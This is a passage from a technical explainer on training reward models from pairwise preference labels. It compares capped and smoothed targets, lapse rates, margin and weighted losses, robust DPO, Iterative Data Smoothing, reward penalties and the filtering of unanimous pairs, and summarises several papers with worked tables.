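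With a lapse rate of 10%, the loss on a single label can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.00. The vote for B also pushes the gap down about 56 times less than it would without lapses. This helps if the judge clicked the wrong button, because one slip does little damage to a well-supported reward. But if the large gap is the mistake, correct labels will take a long time to fix it. The loss is also no longer convex, so training can settle on a suboptimal fit even when the reward is a linear function of fixed features.

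The two methods therefore address different problems. Capping the target limits the gap that a unanimous label favours, but a wrong label still affects the fit almost as much as before. A lapse rate reduces the effect of a wrong label but does not limit the gap. A developer could combine the two methods. With a 10% lapse rate and targets capped at 0.9, the largest gap is log 17, or 2.83 logits.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a lapse rate, a constant chance of a random answer, helps to predict human choices. They taught people to play a grid-based delivery game, then showed them pairs of short segments of play and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They fitted three models of choice, each with and without a lapse rate. They learned the rate from the data, whereas Christiano and colleagues had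 fixed it at 10% without explaining the figure.

| Model of choice | Test loss without lapses | Test loss with lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards in the segment | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Regret (distance from the best possible play) | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| Weighted mix of rewards and the values of the start and end positions | 0.548 | 0.548 |

Adding the lapse term left the results unchanged to three decimal places, which surprised Knox and colleagues. They tried starting values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 for the lapse rate and reported the best result, so a poor starting value is unlikely to explain the lack of effect.

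This result may not generalise. Knox and colleagues removed 93 of their 143 participants, either for failing a test of how the game worked or for preferring to crash into a sheep, and those are the people most likely to answer at random. The remaining losses are also not far below 0.693, the loss from predicting one half every time, which suggests that few predictions were extreme enough for a lapse rate to matter. Because Knox and colleagues calculated the predictions from the game's true reward, the test does not show whether a lapse rate improves learned rewards, which was Christiano and colleagues' reason for using one.

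### Targets graded by stated strength

A single cap treats all strong preferences alike. If annotators also rate how much better the chosen response is, a developer can set a different target for each rating. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple's 2024 report on the models behind its assistant features, gives four such targets. It also mentions an alternative, the margin loss −log σ(Δ − m) that Meta used for its Llama 2 models, where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. The margins in the table are ones Meta's researchers tried.

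| Annotator's rating | Apple's target | Best gap (logits) | Llama 2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 3 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0 |

Apple's gaps are close to Meta's margins, but they have opposite effects in training. With a soft label, the gap settles at the value in the table, whereas with a margin, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The margin only means that the gap must be larger before the loss becomes small, which makes the problem of unlimited gaps worse. For a freely adjustable pair, a margin of 3 raises the gap after a given amount of training from 6.90 to 9.90.

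Apple's researchers say their loss worked better than the margin loss, but they give no figures. They also trained their reward model to predict separate grades for each response's instruction following, length, truthfulness and harmlessness, and report that this improved accuracy too. They don't show how much the soft labels contributed, or whether 0.95 was a better choice for the top rating than 0.9 or 0.99.

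In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise both approaches as ad hoc. They argue that the numbers aren't based on a model of how people choose a rating, and that developers have to retune them whenever the rating scale changes. They propose learning the boundaries between ratings from the data instead.

The criticism is stronger for margins than for soft labels. A target of 0.75 can mean that three quarters of people would choose this response, and a developer can check that by asking more people. Liu and colleagues proposed this meaning for "slightly better", and the small sample of repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* points to a similar number. Checking the top rating would take more work, because distinguishing a true proportion of 0.95 from 0.99 requires a few hundred judgements on pairs that annotators rated "significantly better".

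If annotators instead use the ratings to show how strongly they prefer an answer, the targets no longer predict votes, but they may produce more sensible rewards. For the answer with one misspelt word, a target based on votes is close to 1. But if asked how much better the corrected copy is, an annotator would probably choose "negligibly better". Apple's target would then be 0.65, and the best reward gap would be 0.62 logits.

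Apple's next reward model, described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), also combines a preference loss with grades for individual responses. Apple may therefore have kept the graded targets, though the description doesn't make this clear. For mathematical prompts, Apple replaced the reward model with rule-based checks of the answer. This reduces one drawback of capping, because a correct answer to 17 × 24 can get full reward from the check, regardless of any limit on the preference labels.

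## Smoothing labels and penalising large rewards

With a cap of 0.95, a pair gets the same target whether one judge chose the first answer or twenty did. Smoothing can take the number of votes into account. If k of n judges chose the first answer, a simple version adds half a vote to each side and sets the target to

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1).

For a unanimous pair with n votes, the best reward gap is then log(2n + 1), which is 1.10 logits for one vote, 1.95 for three and 3.71 for twenty. The gap still has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, because doubling the number of votes adds at most 0.69 logits.

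Contested pairs change much less. The gap falls from 1.10 to 1.04 for a fifteen-to-five split and from 2.94 to 2.56 for a nineteen-to-one split. If the one dissenting judge switches sides, the gap rises by 1.15 instead of becoming infinite.

### Pseudo-votes and priors

Adding half a vote to each side has the same effect as adding one judge who declares a tie. The loss from this tie vote increases as the gap between the two responses' rewards grows in either direction, which keeps the gap finite.

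In Bayesian terms, the extra votes are a prior, an assumption about the gap before anyone has voted. Adding *a* votes to each side multiplies the likelihood by [σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))]^a, which is equivalent to assuming that the true share p follows a Beta(a, a) distribution. With a = 1, all values of p are equally likely. With a = 0.5, values near 0 and 1 are more likely than middle values, and the prior implies that 29% of pairs have a true share below 0.05 or above 0.95.

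That is a lot of near-universal agreement to assume in advance, and the data can show whether it is realistic. Under this prior, the chance that four judges all agree is

2 · a(a + 1)(a + 2)(a + 3) / [2a(2a + 1)(2a + 2)(2a + 3)],

which is 55% for a = 0.5 and 40% for a = 1. In the MultiPref test pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, no judge opposed the majority's choice in only 25% of cases. To match that figure, a has to be about 2.6. The target for a unanimous four-vote pair is then 0.72, and the gap is 0.93 logits instead of the 2.20 that half a vote gives.

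This estimate is rough because it ignores ties. The right amount of smoothing also varies between datasets. HelpSteer2's figure of 52% implies a value of about 0.9 if every pair had three judges, and less if many had five.

When judges compare more than two responses, adding pseudo-votes to every compared pair also guarantees a finite fit, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. In the earlier example, A beats B by 20–0, B beats C by 15–0 and A beats C by 16–0. With half a vote added to each side, maximum likelihood puts A 3.05 logits above B and B 2.76 above C. This puts A 5.81 above C, whereas the smoothed A–C votes alone would give a gap of 3.50. Smoothing, like capping, limits each label but does not apply that limit to the gaps in the joint fit.

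An analyst can instead put the prior on each response's score, for example a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The best gap for two responses and n agreeing votes then satisfies

n · (1 − σ(Δ)) = Δ / (2τ²).

The left side is the push from the votes, and the right side is the pull of the prior. The pull of a normal prior strengthens as the gap grows, while that of a pseudo-vote levels off, so a normal prior restrains large gaps more than pseudo-votes do.

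| Agreeing votes | Half a vote added to each side | One vote added to each side | Normal prior, τ = 1 | Fixed smoothing, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.39 | 1.29 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 3.71 | 3.04 | 2.65 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 5.30 | 4.62 | 3.91 | 2.20 |

### Fixed smoothing

The last column shows the more common method, which replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε and a label of 0 with ε, however many people voted. The best gap for a unanimous pair is then log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, this gap is larger than the one from the half-vote rule for pairs with fewer than four votes, and smaller for pairs with more than four.

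If every pair has only one judgement, smoothing by vote count is the same as fixed smoothing. The half-vote rule turns every label into 0.75 or 0.25, which is fixed smoothing with ε = 0.25. On the single-judgement datasets that developers mostly use, smoothing by vote count therefore adds only a way of choosing ε.

Fixed smoothing understates consensus when the consensus is real. If everyone prefers 408 to 398 as the answer to 17 × 24, a target of 0.9 trains the reward model to predict that one judge in ten will choose 398, however many people vote. Under the half-vote rule, the target would reach 0.98 after twenty votes and 0.995 after a hundred.

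### Conservative and robust DPO

One justification for fixed smoothing is that some labels are reversed. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It assumes that each label has a chance ε of being reversed, and it averages the DPO loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite label, with weights 1 − ε and ε. This is the same as training on a target of 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the optimal shift in log-odds for a unanimous pair is about 22, which is finite but still multiplies the odds by about 3.5 billion.

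Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from the same assumption but subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

[−(1 − ε) · log σ(Δ) + ε · log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

If annotators reverse a random share ε of the labels, this loss has the same average as the ordinary loss on the correct labels. It is therefore unbiased, whereas conservative DPO shrinks every gap.

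On a unanimous pair, however, the robust loss has no lower limit. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.69 at a gap of zero, −0.48 at a gap of 4 and −1.00 at a gap of 8. Its slope is σ(Δ) − 1.125, as if the target were 1.125, which no probability can reach. The slope's magnitude never falls below 0.125, so a freely adjustable gap grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its logarithm. Training that takes a hard-label gap to 6.90 would take the robust gap above 125.

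| Votes | Hard labels | Conservative, ε = 0.1 | Robust, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–5 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| 18–2 | 2.20 | 1.52 | infinite |
| 20–0 | infinite | 2.20 | infinite |

An 18–2 split gives an infinite gap because the correction attributes both dissenting votes to reversed labels.

The correction makes sense when many labels help estimate the same parameter. In the earlier reward model that used only length, 70 of 100 judges chose the longer response. If a tenth of all labels were reversed, the true share would be 75%, and robust DPO's correction would recover it. But a network that can fit each label separately never averages over the reversals, and robust DPO makes its problem of infinite gaps worse.

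### Iterative Data Smoothing

Fixed smoothing treats a verdict that fits the rest of the data exactly like one that contradicts it. In Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS), Zhu and colleagues let the labels drift towards the reward model's own predictions instead. Training starts from the ordinary hard labels. In each epoch, or pass through the data, the model first trains on the current labels. The algorithm then replaces each label y with

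(1 − γ) · y + γ · σ(Δ),

where Δ is the model's current reward gap for the pair and γ sets how fast the labels move. (The paper calls this step size β, which here stands for the strength of the KL penalty.)

In their language-model experiments, γ was 0.7. Suppose two pairs start with a label of 1, and after the first epoch the model predicts 95% and 60% for their chosen responses. The labels become 0.965 and 0.72. If the model instead predicts 30%, the label drops to 0.51. If the prediction is still 30% an epoch later, the label falls to 0.36 and now favours the response the judge rejected.

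IDS helps when the judge made a mistake, but it can also erase a correct label that the model hasn't learned yet. Xie and colleagues found that pairs with similar representations get the smallest updates, so IDS would probably weaken labels most on those pairs, even if every judge had spotted the difference.

Zhu and colleagues explain why the method should work by analysing the case in which each response has its own score. The more often judges compare two responses, the faster the gap between their scores moves, whereas the labels always move at the same rate. With many comparisons, the gap reaches the value implied by the votes before the labels have changed much, but with few, the labels drift towards one half before the gap has had time to grow. In their example, judges compare one pair a thousand times and another pair once, and the response that was compared once stays close to its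 starting score.

They also prove that the only resting point is a gap of zero with a label of one half. If so, the accurate fit is temporary, and developers have to stop training at the right time. But the proof requires votes on both sides. For a unanimous pair, their equations have a resting point wherever the label equals the model's prediction. Starting from a gap of zero and a label of 1, training ends where

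Δ · (1 + e^Δ) = R.

R is how fast the rewards change relative to the labels, and it is proportional to the number of votes. If R is 1 for a single vote, the gap settles at 0.40 with one vote, 2.13 with twenty and 3.36 with a hundred. A normal prior on the scores leads to the same equation, with R = 2τ²n. IDS is therefore another form of smoothing by vote count on unanimous pairs with separate scores.

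For contested pairs, the equations don't quite match the printed algorithm. The algorithm moves every label on a pair towards σ(Δ), whereas the equations move the labels of dissenting votes towards 1 − σ(Δ). Under the algorithm, a fifteen-to-five pair with R = 20 settles at 0.88 logits, somewhat below the usual 1.10, rather than at zero.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a reason why developers often train reward models for only one epoch. After a single step from equal rewards, each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their example, the best response should win about 731 of its thousand comparisons with the second. If it then loses its only comparison with the third, the net scores are 461 for the best response, −462 for the second and +1 for the third. Stopping early therefore puts the best response first but gets the sizes of the gaps wrong, with the third response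 far above the second although their true rewards are equal.

In a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, ordinary training overfitted, while the test loss with iterative data smoothing (IDS) kept falling until it converged. A method that subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each reward also overfitted. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be because the rewards were unbounded. The simulation used a single random seed.

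They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A 6-billion-parameter reward model provided both the labels and the true rewards. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss with IDS continued to fall. When they used the reward models to train a language model, the true reward declined after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with IDS.

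The ordinary reward model in that comparison was already the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, so IDS did better than early stopping. But the main experiments don't compare IDS with fixed smoothing, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting the labels rather than just softening them. Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to restore the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of labels could damage the model. Since the simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the experiment doesn't show what IDS does when all the judges share a mistake.

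### Penalties on the rewards

A developer can also leave the labels alone and penalise large rewards. The simplest penalty adds the squares of both rewards to the loss:

−log σ(Δ) + λ · (r_chosen² + r_rejected²).

For a given gap between the two rewards, the penalty is smallest when they are equally far from zero, on opposite sides. The best gap for a unanimous pair then satisfies the same equation as before, with R = 1/λ.

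| λ | Best gap, unanimous pair | Best gap, fifteen-to-five pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.74 |

A moderate penalty therefore reduces the extreme gaps while hardly affecting the others, which rescaling all the rewards can't do. It also acts directly on the gaps in the fitted model, so if A beats B and B beats C, the penalty keeps growing as the rewards of A and C move apart, even if nobody has compared the two.

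Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied where the growth in rewards comes from. A reward is the product of the length of the last layer's weight vector, the length of the feature vector and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In their reward models, the length of the weight vector stayed close to its initial value of 1. The distance between the features of the chosen and rejected responses increased instead, and varied more and more from pair to pair. A penalty on the last layer's weights alone would therefore have had little growth to restrain.

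Their remedy, batch sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds to the loss λ times the square of each training batch's average reward. They present it as a penalty on unusually large rewards in either direction, but the formula does not penalise these directly. If every chosen response in a batch has a reward of 50 and every rejected one has −50, the average is zero and so is the penalty. The gradient they give for the penalty is proportional to each response's own reward, but the formula implies one proportional to the batch average, which is the same for every response.

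The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards in a pair, so it doesn't constrain their midpoint. The BSR penalty does. Averaged over random batches, the penalty equals the square of the overall mean reward plus the variance of the midpoints divided by the number of pairs in a batch. BSR therefore discourages rewards from drifting between prompts, but it sets no limit on the gap within a pair. It can affect the gaps only through the model's shared parameters.

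Hong and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs, using another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. The models trained with BSR agreed best with ArmoRM in all four tests, which combined familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. Their feature vectors also varied less in length than those of models trained the ordinary way.

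Hong and colleagues tested three other losses. One stops widening the gap between the two rewards once it reaches a set size, and it sometimes beat the ordinary loss. Another pushes each reward away from zero as well as widening the gap, and it was consistently less accurate than the ordinary loss. The third divides the gap by √(r_chosen² + r_rejected²), and it did worse than the ordinary loss in every test. They conclude that the size of the features carries useful information. The third loss also can't produce a predicted probability above about 0.80, because the normalised gap can't exceed √2.

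In a larger test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a public dataset and measured its accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts pairs by difficulty.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs by 7.9 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 6.5, so overall accuracy barely changed. Hong and colleagues emphasise the gain on hard pairs. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which pairs matter more when the language model trains on the rewards. The model with λ = 0 was a checkpoint that other developers had released, so part of the difference may come from other training settings.

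BSR looked better in reinforcement learning. The trained language model's ArmoRM score stagnated in the second half of training with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model, but kept rising with BSR. With the 8-billion-parameter reward models, BSR cut the length of the language model's answers by 40% and raised its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by 7%. None of these experiments tested unanimous pairs separately.

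### Learning what each rating means

Smoothing and penalties both require the developer to choose a number. If annotators rate how much better one response is than the other, a model can learn from these ratings some of what the developer would otherwise have to set. Afsharrad and colleagues assume that an annotator's rating depends on where the reward gap, plus logistic noise, falls among a series of thresholds, which the model learns together with the rewards.

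Suppose the thresholds between "equal", "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The probability of "slightly better" is then the chance that the noisy gap lands between 0.5 and 1.5. It is highest when the reward gap Δ is 1.0, halfway between the two thresholds. The probability of "better" is highest at a gap of 2.25. "Much better" is the only rating without a finite target gap, because it has no upper threshold. Its loss is −log σ(Δ − 3), which is Meta's margin loss with a margin learned from the data.

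Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair between the correct thresholds, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on the squares of the thresholds, which they say ensures a finite solution. The penalty prevents this scaling because, if the rewards grew while the thresholds stayed fixed, the "slightly better" pairs would leave their interval. But it does not limit a "much better" pair whose reward gap can grow without affecting the other pairs, so that pair would still need a penalty on its rewards.

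They trained Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and evaluated each on two benchmarks. Their main version, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, had the best average in 7 of the 12 comparisons. It beat soft labels in 11 of them, sometimes narrowly (0.807 against 0.805 for Llama trained on HelpSteer3) and sometimes by a lot (0.843 against 0.722 for Llama trained on HelpSteer2).

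The largest effect was on the size of the mistakes. With Llama and HelpSteer2, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, by an average of 3.83 and by as much as 20. The ordinal model misranked 282, by an average of 0.50 and never by more than 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this as better calibration. However, dividing all of a model's rewards by ten would also make its mistakes ten times smaller, so the comparison should also include the reward gaps on correctly ranked pairs.

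The learned thresholds also compensate for some errors in how annotators use the scale. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved ratings up or down by one level, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they altered every label. Accuracy with the original ratings was 0.843. But all annotators share one set of thresholds, which can't fit both groups if one vendor's annotators express strong preferences and another's express cautious ones, as in HelpSteer3-Preference.

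Liu and colleagues keep the value of each level fixed and show that finer levels still help. They prove that, if labels are right on average, finer ones reduce how much noise a model can fit. In their experiments, a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied a true probability for each pair, which they rounded at random to one of the two nearest levels, with odds that kept the average correct. For example, a pair with a true probability of 0.9 gets a binary label of 1 nine times in ten. With levels of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, it gets 0.8 half the time and 1 otherwise, while a pair with a true probability of 0.6 never gets a 1.

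| Labels | RewardBench accuracy, Llama 1B | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a middle level for ties. The top level is still 1, so a pair with that label has no finite best reward gap, but fewer pairs get the label, and it has stronger support when they do.

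A second experiment shows how much ties can restrain a reward model. Liu and colleagues trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share that were ties. With no ties, the Gemma model's cross-entropy against the true probabilities was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 from predicting a probability of one half for every pair. With a quarter of the pairs tied, it was 0.60. Accuracy on similar data rose only from 93.6% to 94.7%. For the Llama model, cross-entropy fell from 1.04 to 0.33 and accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.4%.

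The models trained without ties ranked responses well but made the reward gaps between them much too large. Tied pairs pull gaps towards zero, as the half-votes at the start of this section do. But because tied pairs are separate from decided pairs, they can restrain the gaps on decided pairs only through shared parameters.

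## Excluding, filtering or up-weighting one-sided pairs

Capping, smoothing and penalties keep unanimous pairs in the data but limit their effect on the scores. The oldest remedy is to leave these pairs out. Some developers of reward models instead keep only the pairs on which judges agree, or train the model to score the two responses further apart when the preference is strong.

### The textbook rules

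In 1954 the psychologist J. P. Guilford recommended not using proportions more extreme than 0.977 or 0.023, according to WordDisk, an online encyclopedia. These limits lie two standard deviations from the mean of the normal curve, so they match the cut-off of about 2.0 that Mosteller had described as common practice. WordDisk also quotes a 1957 text by Edwards, who thought an analyst might use values of 0.99 and 0.01 with 200 or more judges, but advised disregarding anything above 0.98 or below 0.02 with fewer.

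A larger panel justifies a wider limit because it measures an extreme proportion more precisely. The standard error of a distance estimated from a proportion p of n judges is √(p(1 − p)/n) divided by the height of the normal curve at that distance. With 200 judges and a proportion of 0.99, the standard error is 0.26 probits, the same as with 120 judges and a proportion of 0.98.

In small panels, both rules remove only unanimous pairs. A 19–1 split, for example, gives a proportion of 0.95, well inside the limits. Guilford's rule starts to remove pairs with one dissenting vote at 44 judges, and Edwards's at 51.

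Dropping a pair leaves a gap in the table, and the usual averaging no longer works, because each item's average would cover a different set of opponents. Least squares still works. The analyst chooses the scores that minimise

Σ (D_ij − (s_i − s_j))²

over the entries that remain, where D_ij is the normal quantile for the pair, as before. Gulliksen advertised a solution that depends equally on each observation, which also means that it ignores Thurstone's warning that some distances are much less reliable than others. The method needs enough remaining pairs to connect all the items. If the only comparison between two groups was unanimous, dropping it leaves the distance between them undetermined.

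Franceschini and Maisano (2020), in *Adapting Thurstone’s Law of Comparative Judgment to fuse preference orderings in manufacturing*, use Guilford's numbers as a cap instead. They replace any proportion above 0.977 with 0.977 and keep the pair. For the earlier example, in which A beat B by 20–0, B beat C by 15–5 and A beat C by 16–4, the cap puts A 1.39 probits above B. Using the same limit to drop the A–B pair puts A 0.17 probits above B, about an eighth of that gap.

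Deletion would be especially damaging in their own application, where five engineers rank four designs for a pallet-wrapping machine by ease of use. The engineers also rank two imaginary designs that fix the zero and the unit of the scale. One has no ease of use and the other has as much as anyone could imagine. The engineers should nearly always place the real designs between these two, so most comparisons with the imaginary designs will be one-sided. Deleting those comparisons would remove the link between the real designs and the zero point. Capping keeps the link, but the distance from a design to zero then depends heavily on the cap.

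### How deleting unanimous pairs biases the scores

Tsukida and Gupta call deletion "too heavy-handed" because it ignores that people strongly prefer one option. In the example, fitting only the two remaining pairs puts A just 0.29 logits above B, which predicts that 57% of judges would choose A. If that were true, all twenty judges would choose A in about one of every 70,000 panels.

The bias arises because the votes themselves determine which pairs the analyst deletes. When a fraction p of people prefers the first answer and n judges vote, the average share among the pairs that survive is

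(p − pⁿ) / (1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ).

With three judges, this simplifies to (1 + p)/3, which is at most two thirds. The table converts these averages into the reward gap a model would learn from many similar pairs.

| True share | True gap (logits) | Gap after deletion, 3 judges | 5 judges | 20 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.55 | 1.13 | 2.05 |
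| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 2.85 |

Deleting unanimous pairs does little harm when 60% of people prefer one response and twenty judge the pair, because such a panel is almost never unanimous. When 99% prefer it, the panel is unanimous 82% of the time, and a pair survives only if at least one judge dissents. With three judges, deletion makes a true gap of 4.60 look only about twice as large as a true gap of 1.10, so no change in β can restore the original proportions.

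An analyst could try to correct for deleting the unanimous pairs by fitting the probability of each split given that the vote was not unanimous. But the largest vote share left in the data is (n − 1)/n, and the corrected model predicts an average that high only when p is 1. A pair with a single dissenting vote would then get an infinite gap, as unanimous pairs did before they were deleted.

Butler and Whelan's procedure also removes comparisons, but it does not have this bias. It removes only those whose fitted probability is 1 given all the data, and it reports that probability instead of treating the comparison as unobserved.

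Most preference data has only one judgement per pair, so excluding one-sided pairs would delete everything except ties, and the question of bias hardly arises. With two judges per pair, only the 1–1 splits would remain, and every fitted reward gap would be zero.

Even with larger panels, deleting unanimous pairs can remove a whole kind of preference from the training data. If all the judges do the multiplication, they will all prefer 408 to 398 as the answer to 17 × 24, and they will all prefer the right answer in every similar pair. The only arithmetic pairs left to train the reward model would be those where a judge slipped, though plenty of pairs on which judges disagreed about tone would remain.

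### Whether to collect one-sided comparisons

Choosing which pairs to show judges is different from deleting pairs after they vote. If the choice doesn't depend on the votes, it doesn't bias them. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports that experiments can omit many pairs and still give good results if they compare items that are relatively close in quality.

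A one-sided comparison gives little information about the size of the gap between two responses' scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, one judgement carries p(1 − p) units of statistical information about the gap, where p is the probability that a judge prefers a given response. This is 0.25 when judges are evenly split and 0.0099 when 99% agree. The variance of the estimated gap is approximately the inverse of the total information from all the judgements, so a standard error of half a logit requires about 16 judgements in the first case and 404 in the second.

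Under Thurstone's normal curve the ratio is about nine rather than 25, but close pairs are still better for measuring an individual gap.

However, a reward model estimates parameters shared by many pairs rather than a separate gap for each pair, and a one-sided pair can be more useful than a close one for estimating those parameters. In the earlier example where reward depends only on length, each hundred extra words adds 0.85 logits. A pair of equally long responses provides no information about the weight on length, even though judges split evenly on it. For a pair with gap Δ, the information about the weight's relative size is Δ² · p(1 − p).

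| Choice proportion | Gap (logits) | Information about that gap | Information about a shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 0.05 |

Information about the weight peaks at a gap of 2.40 logits, where 92% of judges agree, which in this example is a difference of about 280 words. A pair with 99% agreement is still more informative about the weight than one with 70%. This calculation assumes that reward stays proportional to length over the whole range and that judges never choose at random. Both assumptions are least reliable for the most one-sided pairs, so the calculation supports collecting clear preferences more strongly than near-certain ones.

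Clear preferences also produce more accurate labels. Sun and colleagues model the chance that a judge picks the response with the higher true reward as σ(|Δ|), where Δ is the gap between the two rewards. This chance is 52% for a gap of 0.1, 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3. They therefore argue for comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in reward than two responses to the same prompt. They find no inherent advantage in keeping each comparison within one prompt.

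The psychometric advice suits a researcher who wants to place ten images on a scale, which requires the precise distances that close comparisons provide. Sun and colleagues want a model that puts responses in the right order, so a wrong label is a bigger problem for them than an imprecise distance. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs both the order and the distances, but only among responses to the same prompt. A comparison across prompts partly reflects which prompt tends to get better responses, and that difference has no effect on the optimal language model.

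*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* found it important both to screen out unusual observers and to use a prior that keeps distances finite. Screening can increase the need for the prior, because removing a judge who often disagrees with everyone else can turn a 19–1 split into 19–0.

### Keeping only the pairs on which judges agree

Some developers discard the contested pairs and train on the rest with hard labels. This makes the labels more accurate. If 75% of judges would prefer one answer, a single judge picks it 75% of the time, while a unanimous panel of three picks it 96% of the time.

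The price is a much smaller dataset. Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 judgements on pairs of this kind:

| Use of 3,000 judgements | Pairs kept | Labels for the more popular answer | Labels for the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge per pair | 3,000 | 2,250 | 750 |
| Majority of three judges | 1,000 | 844 | 156 |
| Unanimous panels of three only | 438 | 422 | 16 |

The best of these approaches depends on how easily the model memorises wrong labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that the pairs with the weakest preferences harmed a reward model, which is a reason to filter them out. But filtering leaves a smaller dataset with fewer contradictions, which a flexible network can more easily separate completely. If it does, no reward gap between paired responses has a finite optimum.

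Keeping only unanimous pairs also inflates the reward gaps. If the true share of judges who prefer the first answer is p, the odds that a unanimous panel of n independent judges chose it are (p/(1 − p))ⁿ. The logarithm of these odds is n times the true gap, so a reward model that fits the labels exactly will triple every gap if the panels have three judges. The gap rises from 1.10 to 3.30 at p = 0.75 and from 4.60 to 13.79 at p = 0.99.

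If every panel has n judges, keeping only unanimous pairs stretches all the reward gaps by the same factor, and multiplying β by n would undo this. If some pairs have three judges and others five, their gaps grow by different factors. The filter also changes the mix of pairs, since a panel of three is unanimous 73% of the time when the true share preferring one response is 0.9, but only 25% of the time when it is 0.5. A model that can't fit every kind of pair will therefore fit the one-sided kinds better.

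*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) filters pairs by a model's confidence instead of by human agreement. It trains reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters, starting with 4,600 pairs that experts labelled for how attractive the character is and 4,873 for how consistent it is. The first reward model then scores 20,000 unlabelled pairs. Pairs that score above an upper threshold go straight into the training set, those below a lower threshold are rewritten, and those in between wait for a later round.

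The rewriting makes the pairs more one-sided. Another language model may make the rejected response less fluent, replace it with one written for the wrong character, or strip out gestures and tone. Almost any judge would reject the result, so the new label is probably right. But a model can learn to spot a response in the wrong character's voice without learning to choose between two good performances. The first model already ranks the high-scoring pairs confidently, so its labels will reinforce any systematic mistake it has made.

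### Margins and weighted losses

Developers who have ratings of preference strength can also make the model treat strong preferences differently. Meta's margin loss for Llama 2, −log σ(Δ − m), demands a larger gap when the annotator's rating is stronger. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead multiplied the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference:

−m · log σ(Δ), with m = 1, 2 or 3.

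This is the same as entering each pair that has the strongest rating three times. Its effects are quite different from those of a margin, as the table shows for m = 3. The last row gives the gap after enough training to bring an ordinary, freely adjustable gap to 6.90.

| Votes | Ordinary loss | Margin of 3 | Loss multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–8 | 0.41 | 2.32 | 0.41 |
| 15–5 | 1.10 | 3.70 | 1.10 |
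| 20–0 | 6.90 | 9.90 | 8.00 |

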